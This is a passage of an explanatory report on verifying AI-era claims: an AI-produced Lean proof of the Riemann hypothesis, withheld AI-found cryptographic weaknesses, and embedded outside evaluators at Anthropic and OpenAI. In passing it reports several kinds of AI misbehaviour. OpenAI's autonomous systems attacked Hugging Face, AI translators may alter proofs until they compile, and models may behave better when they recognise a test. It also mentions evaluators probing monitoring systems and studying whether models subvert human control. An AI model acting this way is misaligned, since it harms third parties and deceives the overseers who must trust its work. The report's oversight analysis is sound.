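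The critics have a stronger case about building on the proof. A number theorist who wants to adapt Alpöge's method to another problem has to know why it works, and she can't learn that from the certificate. Few of the critics' opponents deny this. Torres quotes Scott Aaronson, who expected the proof to stand, as saying that mathematicians "won't be satisfied with 17 million lines of Lean" and that distilling the ideas would take years.

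### Towards a version people can read

Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide to the proof the day after the release and a 265-page version the day after that. He wrote it with Claude and two rival AI systems, Codex and Gemini. The guide shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the ceiling on sums over primes. It then derives the ceiling from thirteen hypotheses stated in classical language, but doesn't prove any of them outright.

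On 2 December Olga Holtz posted a much shorter account, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz 2026). It builds on Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. The hard part is the arithmetic bound, which the paper states it does not derive. Both accounts explain fairly well why the ceiling is enough, but neither yet gives a complete human proof that the ceiling holds.

Lean has verified the theorem, but not these accounts. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) warn that an AI translating a written proof into Lean may change the argument until it compiles, so a successful check may be no evidence that the original text is correct. They found that the Lean proof OpenAI released with its result on fluid flow does not match the written one. Alpöge avoided this problem by publishing no written proof, but it will return when someone writes one, because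 the English version can contain a mistake even if the code is correct. Referees will have to read the human version in the usual way, although they will know that its conclusion is true.

Mathematicians are very interested in the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Thorne's talk packed the lecture theatre at Cambridge's mathematics department. Sernau's team had cut the code by a factor of more than 200 in five days, which suggests that much of the original code was unnecessary.

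The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), published on 4 December, it called the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance but did not yet award the prize. It acknowledged that its rules date from a time when formal verification was far less developed, but stood by their principles, which concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". It expects that understanding to be hard to reach. Rubinstein's thirteen unproved hypotheses give some idea of how much work remains.

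## Weaknesses in encryption that only a few people may see

On 2 December 2026, twelve days after the release of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, US agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the encryption people use today. Anyone with a large enough computer can rerun the proof, but outsiders could not check the weaknesses because the agencies did not name the encryption. Anthropic had published other results about encryption two days earlier, and the two were easy to confuse. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, for instance, linked the warning to the published papers, but the companies said three days later that they were unrelated.

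### Why anyone trusts encryption

Nobody has proved that the internet's encryption is secure. RSA, a system from 1978 that is still widely used, depends on multiplication being easier than factoring. It is easy to multiply 53 by 61 and get 3,233, but harder to start with 3,233 and find the two primes. RSA typically uses numbers of more than 600 digits, and no published method lets an ordinary computer factor them in a reasonable time. A fast method might still exist. The main reason to doubt it is that people have studied the problem for about 350 years, as Steven Bellovin of Columbia University points out in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026).

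In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". How much trust an encryption system earns depends on who has tried to break it. If a thousand cryptographers learned the same methods, their failed attempts overlap, so each one adds less evidence that the system is secure. An AI may try attacks that people wouldn't, so its failures are useful new evidence of security, and a success can undo decades of confidence.

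People have had less time to build trust in new encryption. The security writer Bruce Schneier was at first surprised that the government's remedy was to adopt newer algorithms. He reasons in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) that people have studied these much less, which would make them more vulnerable to AI.

He also warns that cryptographers call an algorithm "broken" if it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can use the weakness to read a message. Suppose the best attack on a system is expected to take 2^128 steps and somebody finds one that takes 2^100. Cryptographers would call the system broken, but a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to finish the attack.

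### The published results

A large quantum computer could break RSA, though nobody has built one nearly big enough. In 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, released its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand such a machine. Two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points. Finding the grid point closest to a given spot is easy on graph paper but can be extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions. The standards use structured lattices, which have an extra algebraic pattern that makes the schemes more efficient but may also help an attacker.

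Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a way to exploit the pattern, at least in theory. The company sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government on 16 November and published the papers two weeks later so that other researchers could check them (Otto, 2026, *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). A new panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), gave its opinion the same day.

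CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack is nowhere near practical. It needs a large quantum computer, and against the actual standards it would take vastly more work than earlier attacks, which are themselves far from practical. Even 2^1000 operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards. The group made this estimate with help from AI models it did not name, but the margin is so large that even an enormous error would hardly change the conclusion.

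Cryptographers still care about the result because the number of steps the new attack needs grows more slowly as the structure gets larger. In an invented example, the old attack takes 2^n steps on a structure of size n, and the new one takes 2^(10 × (log₂ n)²).

| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^256 steps | 2^640 steps |
| 1,024 | 2^1024 steps | 2^1000 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^4096 steps | 2^1440 steps |

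The new attack is much worse at size 256 and much better at size 4,096. Both NIST standards keep this size at 256 and get their extra strength by using more components, so the new attack has an advantage only at sizes the standards don't use. But CIRG expects the attack to improve, and says the key question is whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break the standards.

Anthropic also said it had found no better way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers. CIRG attributed this claim to Anthropic and did not present it as confirmed by its members. A reviewer can check an attack by following its steps, but can't judge a failed search without knowing how hard the company tried. The group therefore asked AI companies to share what they attempted, which systems they failed to break, and how much effort they put into each. It also mentioned separate recent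 work that builds on a result from OpenAI and gives slightly faster attacks for ordinary computers in theory.

CIRG recommended that organisations keep moving to the post-quantum standards, because a far smaller quantum computer could break the systems they would otherwise use. It also advised them to choose the highest security level they can support and to make algorithms easy to replace.

### Who is in the review group

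CIRG lists 21 members on its website. Seventeen give only universities or research institutes as affiliations. The other four list IBM, the cryptography firms QEDIT and Duality Technologies, and a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. None lists an AI company, and all serve in a personal capacity. The group does not say on the site how it chose its members, who funds it, or whether any member has consulted for an AI company.

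Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the cryptographers' review group on X, then clarified that it was independent and "not an Anthropic group". Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group had not said how it picks incidents to review or whether it has any formal authority.

Anthropic had sent its results to "several of us", in CIRG's words, almost two weeks before the group became public. So the company chose at least some of the readers, as OpenAI did with the unit distance proof, and CIRG has not said how many of the 21 read the papers. This would be a serious weakness if the papers were secret, but they are public, so any cryptographer who thinks the group was too kind to Anthropic can use them to make that case.

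The members' own work may be a stronger source of bias. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design both standards that the new attack concerns, and several others have spent much of their careers on lattices. They are among the people best able to judge the attack, but they might also prefer to find it harmless. It counts in their favour that they predicted the attack would improve and strongly urged NIST to standardise alternatives with different designs, even if these were somewhat less efficient.

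### The withheld results

In the statement of 2 December, the NSA (the US agency that both makes and breaks codes), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber office said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. In consultation with those companies, they assessed that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told the owners of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

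Both messages can be right, even though they seem to conflict. An adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it decades later. Bellovin notes on SMBlog that the NSA has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more, but he is not worried about who might read his Amazon purchases by then.

A day later, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing "the recent research results reported by Anthropic", and urged organisations to switch to them faster. The privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian thinks NIST was probably referring only to the published work. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), he complains that NIST named no algorithms and did not link to the statement from its home page.

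On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. By then the public had answers to only some of the obvious questions.

| Question | What the public knew by 5 December |
|---|---|
| Who found the weaknesses? | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately |
| What encryption do they affect? | Some of what protects the internet, but not NIST's post-quantum standards |
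| How serious are they? | No immediate threat, according to the companies and the government, who gave no figures |
| How and when did the companies find them? | They withheld the methods and exact dates |
| Which independent experts checked them? | The companies and agencies named none |

Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, notes that neither the companies nor the government would say whether the findings weaken the mathematics or defeat it completely. It is also unclear whether the two companies found the same weaknesses. If they did, each discovery supports the other, but if not, each finding rests on one company's word and whatever checking the government did.

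Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the government's advice on 2 December. Their endorsements are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because the companies endorsed a recommendation to upgrade, which many experts already supported. Endorsements from any companies that relied on the same briefing also add little to one another. Anthropic and OpenAI gave better evidence of their own concern by bringing forward the migration of their systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, because migrating requires money and effort that signing an endorsement doesn't.

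### What people were asked to do

The NSA told operators of national security systems to find and remove several encryption methods that it had not approved. It suggested larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap where operators can't upgrade yet. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, stress that the agency did not say anyone had broken or weakened the unapproved methods.

Ordinary users had much less to do. In *What This Week's Cryptography News Means for You* (2026), Jacob Hoffman-Andrews and Erica Portnoy of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, advised people to keep their software up to date, use unique passwords, and turn on two-factor authentication. The schoolteacher can act on this advice without deciding whom to believe, because it would be sensible even if the secret findings turned out to be wrong.

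A bank or hospital has a harder decision. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed upgrade, which would cost more than a planned one and could take important systems offline. The people running those systems need to know how urgent the danger is and which parts to fix first, but the companies and government withheld those details.

### The case for secrecy and the case against

Publishing a practical attack on encryption could put people's bank accounts at risk, unlike publishing a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Replacing the encryption takes years, and messages that an adversary has already recorded remain exposed even after an upgrade. Withholding the method makes sense if the findings could help someone build a practical attack.

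The secrecy may not last long, though. Two companies separately found weaknesses in recent months, and they noted that "American labs are not the only research labs". Schneier, responding to a report that OpenAI had told its researchers to stop work on cryptography, thought stopping would help for only a few months, until open-source models caught up. The companies also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, who argued that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

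The secrecy was also incomplete. Within a day, outside experts had compared the NSA's list of unapproved algorithms with its earlier advice and were publishing guesses about what the companies had found. A foreign intelligence agency can make the same comparison, and has more cryptographers. Such partial secrecy gives skilled attackers a clue while leaving a hospital's IT manager unsure what to do.

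Secrecy also affects who can speak. As Soghoian understands it, the experts who know the details have promised to keep them secret, and those who go public risk losing access to information about the most significant event of their careers. An expert in that position is at risk of capture, though she could sincerely agree with the official account. Outsiders would learn little from her agreement, because she might stay quiet if she disagreed.

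Meanwhile, rumours spread. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that cryptocurrency prices plunged, cybersecurity shares soared, and a US official felt the need to tell reporters that people didn't have to hoard food.

### Two earlier secrets

The NSA has asked the public to trust its unexplained decisions about encryption before. In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard, or DES. The NSA helped design it, including changes to the tables that scramble the data, and neither IBM nor the agency would fully explain how they had chosen the tables. Many outsiders suspected a back door, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use.

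Critics who suspected a weakness in the tables of the DES cipher were wrong. In 1990 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new attack on ciphers and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of the cipher's designers at IBM, confirmed in 1994 that his team had known about the attack 20 years earlier and had built the tables to withstand it. The team had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because explaining the design would have revealed the attack.

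The critics were right about the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. IBM wanted 64 bits and the NSA wanted 48, and they settled on 56. That left 256 times fewer keys to search than IBM had planned. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned in the 1970s that a well-funded agency could try them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation found a key this way in under three days, with a machine that cost less than $250,000. So the NSA had weakened the part of DES that outsiders could judge, even though its changes to the part they couldn't judge made the cipher stronger. The secrecy also did harm, because designers elsewhere spent years producing ciphers that fell to the attack once it became public.

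In 2006 NIST standardised Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the unpredictable numbers that encryption needs. It used two constants supplied by the NSA. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that whoever chose the constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the output. Shumow and Ferguson couldn't tell whether anyone had done so, and the standard stayed in place. In 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden led most cryptographers to conclude that it contained an NSA back door. NIST then advised against using it and later withdrew it.

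Someone other than its owner may take control of a back door. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks discovered that an intruder had tampered with its software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced one of the constants with one that would let whoever chose it decrypt traffic. Two of those researchers, Matthew Green and Nadia Heninger, now belong to CIRG. Their work on this case gives some reason to think they would speak up if a powerful organisation misled the public about encryption.

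A full explanation of DES would have given away a powerful attack, so even an honest party had a reason not to explain it. With Dual_EC_DRBG, an honest designer would have lost nothing by generating the constants with a public procedure that anyone could repeat. The NSA's failure to do this was therefore much more suspicious.

By this test, Anthropic and OpenAI have a good reason to withhold their methods. They have less reason to withhold the names of any outside experts who checked their work, what those experts examined, or whether they were free to disagree. Soghoian also wants people from outside the intelligence agencies to help decide when the government keeps such a weakness secret. Nobody without access to classified information can say whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses, he notes, and that is a good reason not to let the NSA be the only judge.

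### Proving a secret without revealing it

Cryptographers have a partial substitute for trusted reviewers. In 1985 Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. When he shows them again, you tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. So after 20 correct answers, your friend is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

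Your friend learns nothing more because he already knew whether he had swapped the balls, so he could have predicted every correct answer. A video of the game shouldn't convince the schoolteacher, because the two of you could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. Modern versions avoid this problem by replacing the friend with a mathematical function whose challenges the prover can't control, producing a file that anyone can check.

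People already use such proofs. The cryptocurrency Zcash lets users show that a payment is valid without revealing the amount. Researchers, including Green, have also shown how someone could prove they know a way to break into a piece of software without revealing the method.

In March 2026, researchers at Google estimated that a future quantum computer could break a widely used kind of encryption with far fewer resources than people had thought. They kept the design of their attack secret but published a zero-knowledge proof that it was the stated size and gave correct answers on test cases. Readers did not have to trust Google, or a panel it chose, on those two points. They still had to judge Google's assumptions about future hardware, which the proof did not cover.

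Anthropic and OpenAI could try something similar, but it would be harder. They say there is no immediate threat, so they probably can't demonstrate a weakness by decrypting messages that outsiders have encrypted. They would instead have to prove a mathematical claim, such as that a certain attack needs at most 2^100 steps. In principle, they could write that proof in Lean and then prove in zero knowledge that Lean's kernel accepts it, though this could take a great deal of computing if the proof is long.

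Outsiders would also have to read the claim, so the companies would have to name the encryption and say how much weaker it is. They have so far refused to do either. Somebody would also need to check that the formal statement means what the companies say it does, and that the program producing the proof has no bug that could make a false claim pass.

The biggest limit of a zero-knowledge proof is that it can't show that a company has no faster attack, which is the reassurance the public most wants. It can show that the company has an attack that takes 2^100 steps, but it can't rule out that the company has also found one that takes 2^60.

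## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has named an outside expert who checked its withheld encryption findings. They have been more open about the safety of their models, and in late 2026 both agreed to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators are supposed to have access similar to an employee's and to publish their conclusions. So far the public has seen some of those conclusions but little of the evidence behind them.

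### Six people at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged AI companies to slow down and to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses the risks of advanced AI.

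Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). They can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, get less access and more limited rights to publish.

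Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the material to a few outsiders, who report their conclusions to everyone else. This arrangement deliberately makes readers depend on the outsiders' judgment, so readers have to decide whether the outsiders are competent and free to speak.

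METR did secure one useful right, which is to disclose that Anthropic has redacted something and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. Readers of its reports can at least tell where material is missing, which no one can do with the encryption findings.

### Twice as fast, with most of the evidence missing

On 5 November METR published its first big study based on this kind of access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any speed-up came from using AI to do the research.

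METR's work at Anthropic began on 12 August, two months before the October announcement, and lasted eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly six months of work for one person. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they did not test the unreleased models or ask to. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though METR got more access than it expected.

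The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

speed-up = (points gained per year since October 2025) ÷ (points gained per year before it).

The score was rising an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, an earlier rise of 10 points a year would have become 19.

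That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR varied its assumptions about how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa notes that most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the recent rise look too steep.

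Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup was 1.3 or 3 times, and some colleagues disagreed with the conclusion. It applies only to "well-specified" tasks, which a computer can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned it might be overstating the acceleration if progress on messier work had been slower.

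METR confidently ruled out the explanation that Anthropic had been increasing its training compute faster than before. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. If the contributions add up, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. This estimate is much less certain than the 1.9 figure. Anthropic's researchers disagreed about it, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

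Readers can test little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR, the company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

A committee of the British Parliament asked to see more. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's operations in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the omitted information, even to the committee. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

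### What METR has criticised

The estimate itself is weak evidence about METR's independence. Amodei had been saying since September that AI was speeding up AI research, and White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with the report. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors may like to hear that progress has doubled.

METR's other report of 5 November is better evidence. Anthropic had published a risk report in August, and METR had also read the private version. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and Anthropic thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators,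 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. But it found that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, and that the public report "overall understates" how much AI was accelerating progress. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed. It is unclear whether the review influenced that decision.

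In February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence had since appeared, including METR's own tests, but it wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

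A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish this. However, in both cases METR rejected part of the argument and accepted the reassuring conclusion, though it may well have been right each time. Its independence would face a harder test if it ever decided that a model was too dangerous to keep using, because Anthropic would then have far more money at stake.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised similar access in September, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month placement of six people, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project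 starting in early December.

| Assessor | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can't freely use what staff say |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally |
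| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but thinks the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce agrees about the terms and says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access later, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must also approve the people Transluce sends.

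The rules about conversations are especially tight. Apollo can talk freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and must tell the company before any substantive discussion with someone else. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

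Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a safety monitor for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can tell readers that the company declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. A careful reader would know that the report left something out, but not that it concerned a safety monitor.

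Transluce's terms appear better than METR's at Anthropic in one respect. Its complete, unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone besides the assessor and OpenAI's managers will read them. The committee is independent of those managers but is part of OpenAI's governance. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious gap, because a company can use a model for months before releasing it, and some of the worst risks may arise in that time.

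### How many people can do this work?

According to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), METR tells the press it has about 35 employees. Only some of them evaluate models. Including Apollo's six and smaller teams elsewhere, probably a few dozen people at most now do embedded work, though nobody appears to have published a count. Anthropic alone employs thousands. Gyges concludes that METR could not record what Anthropic is doing, let alone check it.

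A small team of outside evaluators can still find important problems. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Two people later did the same at OpenAI. But so few people can't provide a second opinion from someone with different habits. Because METR assessed both companies, any blind spot in its methods will probably affect both assessments.

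Outside evaluators get their money mostly from donors. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models. According to its donations page on Every.org, it also can't accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

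Gyges argues that this independence is weaker than it looks. He traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a RAND programme paid for by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Gyges admits he can't prove that anyone meant the RAND money to reach METR. Even without such a plan, a donor with Anthropic shares could lose money because of a METR report.

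Neither evaluators nor AI companies appear to publish figures on how often people move between them. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so the company evidently considers such moves a risk. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI thought about buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which speaks well of its motives, but an assessor's owners still have a lot to lose by annoying a company that might one day buy it.

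### Four ways to lose independence

An evaluator can most easily end up serving the company it checks by taking that company's money. METR avoids much of this risk by refusing fees, but not all of it, because free use of models is valuable to a research group.

The prospect of a future job can have the same effect on individual evaluators, because their skills are worth most to the companies they evaluate. METR's *Careers* advertises base salaries competitive with those at top AI companies, which reduces the temptation to move to one, but METR is a nonprofit and has no shares to offer.

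A shared outlook is harder to remove. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. People who share friends and a way of thinking about AI may also share blind spots. METR's staff might be too quick to trust Anthropic's staff, or to accept evidence of dangerous acceleration because the people around them expect it.

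The evaluators also depend on access, which can silence even someone with no selfish motive. Suppose that publishing a criticism would do 10 units of good, and that another year inside the company would do 100. An evaluator who cares only about safety should then keep quiet if she thinks publishing has more than a 10% chance of getting her team thrown out. If she reasons this way every year, she will never publish a criticism that the company would really mind.

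Anthropic itself says that evaluators should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company they evaluate. An embedded team seems unlikely to avoid operational dependence when the company supplies the building, the laptops and the data, and can end the arrangement. A company can also influence evaluations without pressuring anyone, by inviting back the evaluators it finds reasonable.

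### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether such incentives matter comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law requires many industrial plants to get an outside pollution audit each year. Traditionally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

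The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers repeated a random fifth of the pollution readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop coming from the worst polluters.

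Some auditors worked for plants in both halves of the trial, and they reported more truthfully under the new rules, when they no longer needed to please the plant. This is some evidence against Hardwig's view that trust in experts depends mainly on their character.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements. The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because METR has no fee to lose and publishes under its own name, whereas a pollution auditor wrote mainly for the regulator. But Anthropic chose METR, and nobody rechecks a fifth of METR's findings.

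### Bank examiners

Anthropic's comparison was with banking, where researchers have also studied the examiners. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, compares ratings from federal and state examiners, who take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks on a schedule fixed in advance. Because a bank can't choose which kind of examiner comes next, a consistent difference between their ratings must come largely from the examiners.

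Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, and the state examiners then reversed some of the downgrades. Where state examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed, and fewer repaid the government aid they had received.

The study found no support for the idea that state examiners were more lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The difference was related to how much weight the examiners gave to the local economy and, to some extent, to their resources. A state examiner who goes easy on the town's main lender may be sincerely worried about the people who would lose their loans. Future jobs do seem to matter in patent examination. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018) that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them.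 A cooling-off period before AI evaluators could join the companies they evaluate would address the influence of future jobs, but not leniency that comes from concern for the people a strict judgment would hurt.

The closest parallel to METR's position is the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which stations examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, its president asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its examiners had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks and to their own bosses, and were reluctant to speak up. One person he interviewed reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks.

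The New York Fed then hired more outspoken specialists, including Carmen Segarra, a lawyer whom it placed at Goldman Sachs in late 2011. She concluded that Goldman had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her superiors pressed her to change that finding. They fired her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, which ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on in 2014. The New York Fed denied firing her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit. Whatever the reason for her firing, the recordings captured officials being strikingly hesitant with the bank they supervised.

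These examiners had legal powers, and Goldman could not have made them leave. Anthropic can end METR's work there at any time, because METR has no such powers. So the banking comparison is less reassuring than Amodei seems to have intended. But it also overlooks an advantage METR has. Outsiders usually can't tell when bank examiners have been too soft, because their findings are confidential, whereas METR publishes work that outsiders can criticise.

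### What only an insider can see

Gyges reasonably prefers a real regulator to an embedded nonprofit, but outsiders wouldn't necessarily learn more if METR left. Until recently, evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. An evaluator who can examine training records and what the model did while staff used it has evidence that is harder to fake.

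METR's criticism of the August report shows the value of access. Only someone who had read both the public and private versions could have noticed that the public one was more reassuring. If Anthropic had kept METR out, the public would have had only the statement "not yet by a factor of 2".

The published criticism also counts against the strongest form of Gyges's argument, that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. But outsiders can't know how many criticisms METR decided not to make, or made only in private. Each company in METR's early 2026 pilot assessment received a private report and approved which non-public information could appear in the public one, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Access gives an evaluator better evidence but also a reason to be careful about using it, so the practical question is how to weaken that reason without losing the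 evidence.

### Remedies and what they cost

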